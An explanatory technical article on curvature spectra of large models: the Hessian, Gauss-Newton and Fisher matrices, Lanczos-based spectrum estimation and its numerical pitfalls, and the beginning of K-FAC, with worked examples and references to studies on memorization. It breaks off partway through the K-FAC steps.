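# Curvature spectra of large models as tools for locating learned structure

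## What loss curvature is and which matrices measure it

The loss curvature of a neural network measures how sharply the network's error bends upward as its weights move away from their current values in a given direction. In a large model, the error curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most. Sorting the directions by curvature gives a curvature spectrum. Researchers first used curvature to train networks faster, and later to shrink them or trace their outputs back to training data. More recently, they have used spectra to investigate where a trained model stores what it has learned.

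### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a network that takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor those predictions are. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average over positions. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

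Most current language models are transformers. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. In the MLP block, one matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and another matrix shrinks it back. At the end, an unembedding matrix produces a score, called a logit, for each possible token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

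*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer with 12 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The model has 168 million weights, about a tenth of them in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Curvature along a direction

Put all the weights in one long vector θ, and let v be a direction, meaning a vector of length one in the same space. After a small step of size ε along v, the loss is approximately

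L(θ + εv) ≈ L(θ) + ε g'v + ½ ε² v'Hv

where g is the gradient and the prime turns a column vector into a row, so that g'v and v'Hv are single numbers. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives: its entry in row i and column j tells how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. The number v'Hv is the curvature along v. Late in training the slope term is small for most directions, and the curvature term largely decides what a step costs.

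The direction of greatest curvature is the first eigenvector of H, and its curvature is the largest eigenvalue. Among the directions perpendicular to it, the one with the greatest curvature is the second eigenvector, and so on down to the smallest eigenvalue, which may be negative. To second order, the changes in loss due to curvature from steps along different eigenvectors add. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025), a study of biological and artificial systems near an optimum, compares the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters in place. A soft spring lets the parameters move further than a stiff one for the same increase in loss.

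For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might have the loss L = (100a² + b²)/2. Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting with both weights at zero, a step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along b raises it by 0.005. The direction halfway between them has curvature 50.5, so a step of 0.1 along it raises the loss by about 0.25. Each eigenvector here is a single weight, but eigenvectors generally mix many weights. Bauer and colleagues likewise found that soft directions do not usually line up with individual components of a system. The curvature values also depend on the choice of coordinates. Replacing a with c = 10a rewrites the loss as (c² + b²)/2, and both directions then have curvature 1.

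For the 168-million-weight transformer, H has about 28 quadrillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. They either multiply it by selected vectors or replace it with something more compact. To choose a replacement, they first split H into two parts.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the remainder

The loss can bend for two reasons. The network turns weights into logits, and that function may be curved. A loss function then turns logits into a number, and it may be curved too. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the Hessian as a sum that keeps the two apart. For one training example it is

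H = J'SJ + Σₖ rₖ Hₖ

For a single example, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights is JᵀSJ + Σₖ rₖHₖ. The matrix J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight, and S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The scalar rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k, and Hₖ is the Hessian of that logit with respect to the weights. Averaged over the data, the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G and the second is a remainder R.

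G is the Hessian we would get if we replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current weights and left the loss function unchanged. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex functions of the network's output, so G has no negative eigenvalues, though R may have them.

A network with two weights in sequence shows how much the remainder can matter. Let the output be w₁w₂, the target 0, and the loss ½(w₁w₂)², with both weights equal to 1. The eigenvalues of G are 2, for raising both weights equally, and 0, for raising one while lowering the other equally. The eigenvalues of H along the same directions are 3 and −1, so the loss curves downward in the direction where G has zero curvature.

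G and H can differ in networks that use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-layer network, contrary to Martens's remark that the matrices coincide in ReLU networks wherever H exists. Within a single layer, the second derivatives of the network's output vanish, but the mixed derivatives between layers do not, just as in the product w₁w₂. G is therefore exact for each layer taken by itself but can be inaccurate for interactions between layers.

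Hong and colleagues list conditions under which the remainder R is zero or negligible. One is that the model predicts every example almost perfectly, so that each rₖ is near zero; a zero average gradient is not enough. A language model cannot meet this condition everywhere, because many contexts have several plausible next tokens. R would also vanish with enough data if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies in every context, because the errors rₖ would then average to zero, though real models do not match those frequencies exactly.

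Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectra of H and G for a small transformer trained with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. The largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed at all three batch sizes. But when the team rescaled each weight as the training algorithm Adam does, the negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. The eigenvectors for these negative eigenvalues lay almost entirely in the expanding matrices of the MLP blocks. The team suspects that the cause is neurons that hardly ever activate.

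They also tested how far from the current weights a quadratic approximation of the loss built on G can be trusted. At each tenth of the training run, they replaced the real loss with this approximation, continued training, and compared the results. With batches of 64, the approximation started at the halfway point almost immediately failed to predict the improvement in loss to within 10%. When started at 90% of training, it stayed within 10% for another 8.4% of the total training budget. Curvature is therefore a much better guide to a nearly finished model than to a half-trained one, which suits researchers who want to interpret finished models.

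### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix comes from statistics and is defined using only first derivatives. For each input, one draws a label at random from the model's own probabilities, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights, and multiplies this gradient vector by its own transpose to get a matrix. The Fisher matrix is the average of these matrices over draws and inputs.

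For softmax with cross-entropy, the result is exactly G. Write z for the logits, p for the probabilities, y for the label and e for the vector with a 1 at the label's position and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

−z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The label enters only through the first term, which is linear in z, so it does not affect the second derivatives. These form the matrix S = diag(p) − pp', which depends only on the predictions. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) identify this independence from the label as the link between the two matrices.

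For the Fisher matrix, the gradient of the log-probability is J'(e − p), and its outer product is J'(e − p)(e − p)'J. When the label is drawn at random from p, the average of (e − p)(e − p)' is the covariance matrix of the draw, which is again diag(p) − pp'. Both derivations therefore give J'(diag(p) − pp')J. For example, if a token has probability 0.7, its diagonal entry in S is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Under sampling, the token's error is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so the average squared error is also 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

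As Martens points out, the equality holds only if the softmax is treated as part of the loss rather than the network. Treating it as part of the network means linearizing the probabilities instead of the logits, which gives a different Gauss-Newton matrix.

The Fisher matrix F measures how much a small weight change alters the model's predictions. For a small change d, ½ d'Fd approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions before and after the change. A small step in a direction with almost no Fisher curvature therefore barely changes the predictions on the chosen data. Because the matrix doesn't depend on the correct answers, it can be computed without labelled data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, where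 they sampled labels from the models they were studying.

### The empirical Fisher

Many programs use the labels in the dataset instead of sampling labels from the model. The resulting average of gradient outer products is called the empirical Fisher. Despite its name, it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the labels do not come from the model.

A model with two classes illustrates the difference between the empirical Fisher and the true Fisher. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset, and let z be that label's logit minus the other logit. The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher for z is (1 − p)². The true Fisher averages the squared slope over both possible labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, which gives p(1 − p).

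| Probability of the given label | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

As the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the true Fisher falls about 25-fold and the empirical Fisher falls 2,500-fold. The empirical Fisher is 99 times too small for memorized text (bottom row) and 99 times too large for text to which the model assigns very low probability (top row). A spectrum built from it therefore gives far too much weight to tokens that the model gets wrong, which is a serious distortion for anyone looking for memorized material.

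The two matrices agree when the model's probabilities are right. If the label with probability 0.99 turns up 99 times in 100 and the other label once, the empirical values average to 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801, which is 0.0099. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain that this requires a model able to represent the true distribution and enough data relative to its capacity to find it. They consider both unlikely in deep learning, where networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. High accuracy does not ensure that the matrices agree. In their logistic-regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a poor match at the minimum for models with at least 85% accuracy, and a good match for a correctly specified model with 73%.

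The empirical Fisher's failure is clearer with squared error. In an example from Martens, a single weight θ has loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. The true Fisher is also 1, but the empirical Fisher is θ², which falls to zero as θ approaches its best value. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher is better understood as measuring how much gradients vary from example to example. That may be why it works well in some training algorithms despite being a doubtful measure of curvature.

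Saving compute is not much of a reason to use the empirical Fisher, because sampling one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's outputs to training documents, still chooses observed labels, on the ground that the curvature in its derivation belongs to the training objective. That is a good reason to want the Hessian at the observed labels, but a weaker reason to use outer products of gradients, because, as Martens notes, averaging those over observed labels does not in general give the Hessian.

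The terminology is also inconsistent. Kunstner and colleagues note that statisticians often say "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and sampled labels, which machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher. Some machine-learning papers also write "Fisher" for the empirical one. The only safe way to tell which matrix a published spectrum describes is to check where the labels came from.

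### One example or the average

All these matrices are averages over data, and ordering directions by curvature can give a quite different result for the average than for any single example. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples. Each has a private direction, perpendicular to all the others, in which only its own loss is curved, with curvature 50. Every example's loss also has curvature 1 in one shared direction. For any single example, the private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one. In the average, each private direction has curvature 50/1,000 = 0.05 and the shared direction still has curvature 1, which makes the shared direction 20 times as sharp.

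Merullo and colleagues build on this reversal. Earlier work had linked memorized examples to sharp curvature, one example at a time. Merullo and colleagues argue that these sharp directions differ from example to example and largely cancel in the average, while mechanisms that many inputs use stay sharp. In the Fisher matrix, contributions are never negative, so the sharp directions are diluted, as in the example above, rather than cancelled. The dilution is weaker when examples share directions, so a passage that recurs thousands of times in the data, or a group of memorized passages that rely on the same weights, could stay fairly sharp. A spectrum averaged over memorized passages alone would also weight the directions differently from one averaged over ordinary text.

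There is also a tension with the bottom row of the table. When a model recites a passage with near certainty, S is tiny, so J'SJ can be large only if small weight changes cause large changes in the logits. Whether memorized text is sharp with respect to the weights therefore has to be tested empirically, since it doesn't follow from the definition of memorization.

### Weights or inputs

Some studies of memorization hold the weights fixed and measure the loss's curvature with respect to the input. This can be very different from its curvature with respect to the weights. For example, if a network has one weight w, output wx and loss ½(wx − y)², the second derivative is x² with respect to the weight and w² with respect to the input. With x = 10 and w = 0.1, the first is 100 and the second is 0.01.

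In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) scored each training image by the curvature of the loss with respect to changes in the image, averaged over training. The images with high scores were unusual, mislabeled or conflicting, the kinds a network is most likely to memorize.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its measure is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian with respect to the image. The average of this sum over the training set rose with the share of generated images that were copies of training images, but the sum for a single image did not predict how often the model reproduced that image.

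Results like these show when a model has begun to memorize, or which examples are at risk. They cannot by themselves show where in the model the memorized material is, because they do not identify any direction in the weights.

### Claims about what a spectrum reveals

Researchers have hoped to learn three things from the spectrum in the weights. One is which features a model has learned. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text. This would work only if individual eigenvectors, or at least small groups of them, matched features that someone can identify independently.

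Merullo and colleagues place memorized material among the weight directions in which the loss is flat on average, and propose removing those directions to stop a model from reciting its training text. This works only if memorized text depends on those directions much more than ordinary text does.

Finally, curvature may help identify which behaviors break easily. Merullo and colleagues report that removing flat directions impairs arithmetic and fact recall but leaves logical reasoning largely intact. If that pattern is general, a spectrum could be used to predict which abilities, or which safety training, a small change to the weights is likely to damage.

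## Estimating a spectrum without storing the matrix

Researchers can multiply a Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, with about twice the work of computing a gradient. The result has one entry per weight, like the gradient. These products are enough to estimate the largest eigenvalues and the rough shape of the whole spectrum.

### Hessian-vector products

The exact method, which Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, differentiates twice. The software computes the gradient g and keeps a record of every operation along the way. It then takes the inner product of g with the chosen vector v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. Because v stays fixed, the result is

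∇(g'v) = Hv

For example, the two-weight network from the previous section has loss ½(w₁w₂)² and gradient (w₁w₂², w₁²w₂). The inner product of the gradient with v = (1, −1) is w₁w₂² − w₁²w₂. Differentiating this with respect to each weight and setting both weights to 1 gives (−1, 1), which is −1 times v. This recovers the earlier eigenvalue of −1 without writing out H.

We compute J'SJv, the product of the Gauss-Newton matrix J'SJ and a vector v, from right to left. Jv is the change in the logits when the weights move along v. We multiply that change by S, then multiply the result by J' using backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, which gives a vector with one entry per weight.

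*Hessian Surgery* (2026), a paper on correcting image classifiers after training, reports that an exact matrix-vector product takes two backpropagation passes. For a classifier with 23 million weights and a batch of 128 images, one product took about 5 seconds on an ordinary Apple processor.

Large language models are harder, mainly because of memory. As Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer*, the second differentiation needs the record of the first, which doubles the memory for intermediate values. Models of this size also have to be split across several GPUs. The usual software for doing this during training exchanges gradients outside the record and then discards them, leaving nothing to differentiate a second time. The HessFormer software package avoids this problem by placing whole layers on different GPUs and keeping the record intact, but only one GPU works at any moment. Granziol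 allotted 24 GPU-hours per product for a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

The alternative is to compute two ordinary gradients at slightly different weights and subtract:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev (2026) use this finite-difference formula in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. Each GPU shifts its share of the weights by ε along v, runs a normal gradient pass, shifts them back by 2ε for a second pass, and restores them. The method doesn't differentiate anything twice, so standard training software works unchanged. On a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, spread over eight GPUs, one Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds with a batch of 80 sequences. HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch of 32.

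The formula is an approximation, and reducing the step size ε decreases its truncation error but increases its rounding error. Take the loss θ⁴, whose curvature at θ = 1 is 12. The formula gives 12 + 4ε², so a step of 0.1 yields 12.04 and a step of 0.01 yields 12.0004. But 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so each gradient, which is close to 4, may be off by about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the formula divides this error by ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, rounding can change the answer by 0.05. The two errors are equal at a step of about 0.005.

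Granziol and Juarev derive the same trade-off for networks in general. Truncation error is proportional to ε² and rounding error to 1/ε, so the best step size scales with the cube root of machine precision. They put it at 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit numbers and about 0.1 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits.

Even with a large step, the formula returns the exact average of Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv. A longer segment smooths out small-scale variation in the loss. This average may be more useful than the curvature at a point to someone who plans to move the weights a similar distance.

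### Power iteration and the Lanczos method

The simplest way to find the largest eigenvalue is power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length one, and repeats the last two steps. Any starting vector is a mixture of eigenvectors, and each multiplication by H scales every eigenvector's share by its eigenvalue, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate the mixture.

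Suppose H is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0, and the start vector is (1, 1, 1)/√3. Multiplying by H once turns the vector to the direction (10, 1, 0). A second product gives the curvature along that direction, 9.91, and a third improves the estimate to 9.999. Progress is much slower when the top eigenvalues are close together. If they were 10 and 9.9, the component along the second eigenvector would shrink by only 1% per step relative to the first, and reducing it 100-fold would take about 460 steps.

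Power iteration starts from a random vector because a fixed one can fail. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that any fixed start vector is perpendicular to the top eigenvector of some matrices, and power iteration misses the top eigenvector of those matrices. They add that no known deterministic algorithm comes close to the speed of power iteration with a random start.

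Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, which may be negative. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) wanted the largest positive eigenvalue in *Learning Rate Matters*, a study of LoRA, so they chose the Lanczos method. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights. For the added matrices of a single layer, up to 100 Lanczos steps took around 10 minutes on one GPU.

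Power iteration throws away every vector except the latest. The Lanczos method uses them all. After m steps from a start vector b, it has explored the space spanned by b, Hb, H²b and so on up to Hᵐ⁻¹b, which mathematicians call a Krylov subspace, and it gives the best picture of H available within that space. Chen (2024) sets out the algorithm in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*. Starting from a unit vector q₁, step n goes as follows:

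1. Multiply by the matrix: y = Hqₙ.
2. Record the curvature along qₙ: αₙ = qₙ'y.
3. Remove the parts of y that lie along the two latest vectors: z = y − αₙqₙ − βₙ₋₁qₙ₋₁, with β₀ = 0.
4. Record the length of what is left, βₙ = ‖z‖, and rescale it to get the next vector, qₙ₊₁ = z/βₙ.

Two subtractions are enough because H is symmetric. For j < n − 1, the component of Hqₙ along qⱼ equals the component of Hqⱼ along qₙ. This component is zero because Hqⱼ lies in the span of q₁ to qⱼ₊₁, and qₙ is perpendicular to all of those vectors.

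The numbers α and β form a small matrix T, with the α's on the diagonal, the β's directly above and below it, and zeros everywhere else. T has only m rows, so its eigenvalues are easy to compute. These eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H.

Two steps can be worked by hand for the diagonal matrix H with entries 10, 1 and 0. With q₁ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the product Hq₁ is (10, 1, 0)/√3 and α₁ is 11/3, or 3.67. Subtracting α₁q₁ leaves (19, −8, −11)/(3√3), whose length is β₁ = 4.50. Dividing by β₁ gives q₂ = (0.813, −0.342, −0.471), and the curvature along q₂ is α₂ = 6.73. So T has 3.67 and 6.73 on its diagonal and 4.50 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 9.95 and 0.45.

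After two products, the estimate of the top eigenvalue is nearly right, and slightly better than the 9.91 that power iteration reached with as many products. The second Ritz value, 0.45, does not match any eigenvalue but represents both 1 and 0, whose average is 0.5. A third step would recover all three eigenvalues exactly.

Combining q₁ and q₂ in the proportions given by T's eigenvectors produces approximate eigenvectors of H, called Ritz vectors. The first is (0.997, 0.058, −0.047), close to the true (1, 0, 0). The second is (−0.004, 0.669, 0.743), an almost even blend of the two remaining eigenvectors. Anyone looking for a learned feature in the second direction would be examining a mixture that depends on the start vector. Computing Ritz vectors requires the q's, so if a run discards them to save memory, it gives only eigenvalues, and getting the directions requires repeating the run.

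### From a trace to a whole spectrum

The sum of the eigenvalues of a matrix H equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Hutchinson's estimator estimates the trace by averaging v'Hv over random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each v'Hv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs i and j. The diagonal terms equal Hᵢᵢ because vᵢ² = 1, while the other terms are as likely to be added as subtracted, so they average to zero. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places, v'Hv is 3 or 1 with equal chance, and its average is the true trace, 2.

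*Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm, averages 100 such draws to estimate the trace for an image classifier and uses Lanczos to find the top 50 eigenvalues. Reporting both makes sense because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace, so a matrix with eigenvalues 100 and −100 has the same trace as a matrix of zeros.

The number of eigenvalues of H within a range is also the trace of a matrix, one with the same eigenvectors as H but with every eigenvalue inside the range replaced by 1 and every other eigenvalue by 0. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates these counts for all ranges at once. It starts Lanczos from a random vector, which on average overlaps equally with every eigenvector, and weights each Ritz value by the square of the first entry of the matching unit eigenvector of T. The weights add up to 1, so multiplying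 a weight by the number of rows in H estimates how many eigenvalues that Ritz value represents.

In the worked example the weights are 0.339 and 0.661. Multiplied by three, they give an estimated 1.02 eigenvalues near 9.95 and 1.98 near 0.45, close to the true spectrum of one eigenvalue at 10 and two at 1 and 0. The weighted average of the Ritz values is 3.67, which equals the average of the true eigenvalues, and the averages of the squares and cubes also match. In general, m steps reproduce the averages of the first 2m − 1 powers of the eigenvalues, with each eigenvalue weighted by the start vector's squared overlap with its eigenvector. They do not reproduce the individual eigenvalues, and very different spectra can share the same first few averages.

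Averaging over several start vectors reduces the effect of chance. In *WinQ*, a study of training models to work with low-precision weights, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 200 start vectors and ran 100 steps from each on a Llama model with a billion weights. One spectrum therefore required 20,000 matrix-vector products.

### Lost orthogonality and ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos vectors are all perpendicular. On a computer, each subtraction leaves a small rounding error, and the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular. Once a Ritz value has converged to the top eigenvalue, later vectors should have no component along the top eigenvector. Rounding error reintroduces a small one, and repeated multiplication by H amplifies it, as in power iteration. The method then finds the same eigenvalue again. These duplicates, called ghost eigenvalues, can make one sharp direction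 look like a cluster.

Re-orthogonalization corrects the loss of orthogonality by removing from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones, instead of only the last two. It works well but requires keeping every vector in memory. Chen treats the step as optional because the loss of orthogonality does little harm in many uses of the algorithm. The loss does matter, however, in a study that counts outlying eigenvalues.

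Granziol ran Lanczos with and without re-orthogonalization on a 1.5-billion-weight model. The range of the spectrum and the shape of its bulk were much the same, but the run without re-orthogonalization had several ghosts after only 25 steps. He recommends staying below 20 steps when there isn't enough memory to re-orthogonalize, and often uses 10 for the largest models. Meterez and colleagues found that Lanczos without re-orthogonalization quickly lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision. These two limits need not conflict, because the safe number of steps depends on the matrix. Ghosts appear only after a Ritz value has converged, and eigenvalues far from the rest converge early.

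The weights can help identify ghosts. In a matrix with 1.5 billion rows, a single eigenvalue should have a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Granziol dismissed one outlier as a probable ghost because its weight was about 10⁻²⁷. By the same test, some of his results for the 70-billion-parameter model look doubtful. A single eigenvalue of that model should have a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but two Ritz values from the run on news text had weights of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. A real eigenvalue can have a small weight if the random start vector happens to be nearly perpendicular to its eigenvector, but weights this small would be rare.

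### Tests of step size, precision and sample size

Granziol and Juarev varied the finite-difference step size ε on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used 1,000 examples from its public training set, a text collection called the Pile, and re-orthogonalized at every iteration. Step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ gave a spectrum with clear outliers. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the outliers no longer stood apart, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A bad step size can therefore produce a smooth bulk that looks like a legitimate result, so a spectrum from a single step size is weak evidence that a model has no outliers.

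The range that worked is also lower than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that their theory suggests for 32-bit arithmetic. The theoretical range depends on the size of the gradient and the higher derivatives of the loss, which vary between models and between directions. It is a reasonable place to start a search, but the search is still needed.

The failure at 10⁻⁵ may come from rounding, which the theory leaves out. A random unit vector in 160 million dimensions has entries of about 1/12,600, so a step of 10⁻⁵ moves a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most weights of that size would not change. A step of 10⁻⁴ moves them by about four times the gap. If this explanation is right, larger models need larger steps. In a model with 120 billion weights, a random step of 10⁻⁴ moves each weight by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Granziol and Juarev used that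 step for their 120-billion-weight model and did not repeat the run with other step sizes. The problem may be partial, because smaller weights would still change, as would weights moved by a step concentrated on fewer of them.

They also found that storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 or 32-bit format gave nearly the same spectrum for Pythia-160M, apart from slightly broader outliers at a step of 10⁻³. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16, and gained nothing by going from 32 to 64 bits, but they were trying to resolve very small eigenvalues over many more steps. Low-precision storage seems to be adequate for outliers but not for the tail.

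The amount of text used to compute each product seems to matter little, at least in small models. Using 30 times more data barely changed the Pythia-160M spectrum, and Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Lee and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough to estimate the top eigenvalue of a LoRA layer. But when Granziol increased the sample for the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the negative eigenvalues seen with less data disappeared. Negative eigenvalues measured on a small sample may therefore be an artifact of that sample.

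### How many steps a spectrum needs

The number of Lanczos steps determines how far below the largest eigenvalue λ₁ a spectrum can be trusted. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m². This is because every vector Lanczos can reach in m steps is a polynomial in H, of degree below m, applied to the start vector. To separate two eigenvalues, a polynomial has to change noticeably between them. If its values stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from 0 to λ₁, a polynomial of degree m can have a slope of at most 2m²/λ₁, reached only at the ends of the interval. It can therefore distinguish eigenvalues near zero that are roughly λ₁/m² apart. In the worked example, two steps should resolve eigenvalues down to about 10/4 = 2.5, and the method did merge the eigenvalues 1 and 0.

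This argument suits the Gauss-Newton matrix, where zero is at the end of the interval. When a Hessian has negative eigenvalues, zero lies inside the interval, where polynomials change more slowly. Meterez and colleagues found larger errors for the Hessian, which they attribute to having to resolve both ends of the spectrum first. This in effect halves the number of steps.

| Study | Weights in the model | Steps per start vector | Re-orthogonalization | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest |
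|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | None | 1/100 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 | None listed | 1/10,000 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | Full | 1/1,440,000 |

The last column applies the rule of thumb and assumes that rounding does no damage, so it flatters the two runs without re-orthogonalization.

Granziol and Juarev ran their 10 steps on an open-weight model from OpenAI, using passages of 64 tokens. They kept only the vectors the recurrence needs, because the model was too large for them to store the rest. They saw no obvious sign of rounding problems, which is plausible after so few steps. The run can reveal very large eigenvalues, positive or negative, but gives almost no information about the other eigenvalues.

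Granziol's 10-step run on the 70-billion-parameter model found a very lopsided spectrum. On Wikipedia text, the weights of nine of the ten Ritz values together corresponded to about 50 directions, and the tenth value, 0.0145, represented the other 70 billion. On news text, the corresponding value was about 10⁻⁶. Both values are far too small for 10 steps to resolve when the largest eigenvalues are in the tens of thousands, and Granziol says he cannot tell whether these directions are perfectly flat or only nearly so. A run like this therefore cannot rank the flat directions where Merullo and colleagues look for memorized text.

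Meterez and colleagues prioritized running many iterations. For the small transformer from the previous section, they kept all 1,200 vectors in 32-bit precision, which took about 750 GB across 16 H100 GPUs. Each product used 10 million tokens, so a single run processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as were used to train the model.

They used only one random start vector per matrix and found that, for a fixed number of matrix-vector products, the number of steps always limited accuracy. Deep in the tail, each Ritz value represents a large block of eigenvalues, and chance differences average out within the block. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) supports this choice by proving a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. Slightly more than 12/t steps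 suffice to keep this distance below a fraction t of the spectrum's full range. An error of 1% therefore takes 1,201 steps, and for a matrix with 168 million rows the theorem then requires only one start vector. With 10 steps the theorem guarantees nothing, because the error it allows is larger than the entire range.

Accuracy to within 1% of the spectrum's range is still coarse for directions whose curvature is thousands of times smaller than the largest. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature* (2022) warns that the Wasserstein distance may be unsuitable when one region of a spectrum needs much higher precision than the others. Searching for structure among flat directions is such a case.

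Meterez and colleagues computed error bands for each part of the spectrum. For any value λ, they added one row and column to T and adjusted the new corner entry so that λ became an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. The weights above λ give a lower limit on the number of eigenvalues larger than λ, and adding λ's own weight gives an upper limit. The bands cover the error from stopping after 1,200 steps but not the error from the random choice of start vector. The team checked for both kinds of error by running the method on artificial matrices with known spectra, and the estimates stayed close to the true values far into the tail.

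The same method is not feasible for the largest models. Storing 1,200 vectors for a model with 120 billion weights would take 576 terabytes, so researchers who need directions from deep in the spectrum usually use structured approximations such as K-FAC.

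## K-FAC and EK-FAC step by step

K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, describes the curvature of a weight matrix using two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its output. Martens and Grosse developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to train networks faster using the inverse of the Fisher matrix. The same factorization gives every eigenvalue and eigenvector, from the sharpest direction to the flattest, while a short Lanczos run resolves only the sharpest directions. But K-FAC relies on assumptions that don't hold exactly in a language model.

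### From one gradient to two factors

A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to give the output s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. Raising the weight in row i and column j changes output i in proportion to aⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is gᵢaⱼ. These derivatives form the gradient matrix, which is the outer product ga'. For example, if a = (1, 2) and g = (3, −1), the gradient matrix has rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2).

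The Fisher matrix averages products of slopes. For the weights at (i, j) and (k, l), the product is gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ, which is an entry of gg' times an entry of aa'. The Kronecker product, written ⊗, collects all such products by replacing each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The part of the Fisher matrix that belongs to W, known as its block, is therefore

F = E[gg' ⊗ aa']

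where E stands for the average over text and over labels sampled from the model. Up to this point nothing is approximate. Some papers write the two factors in the opposite order because they flatten W by columns instead of rows.

Dangel and colleagues describe the exact block as a sum of Kronecker products. In general, no single Kronecker product equals such a sum, but K-FAC uses one anyway:

F ≈ E[gg'] ⊗ E[aa'] = B ⊗ A

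In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run text through the model and record a at every position.
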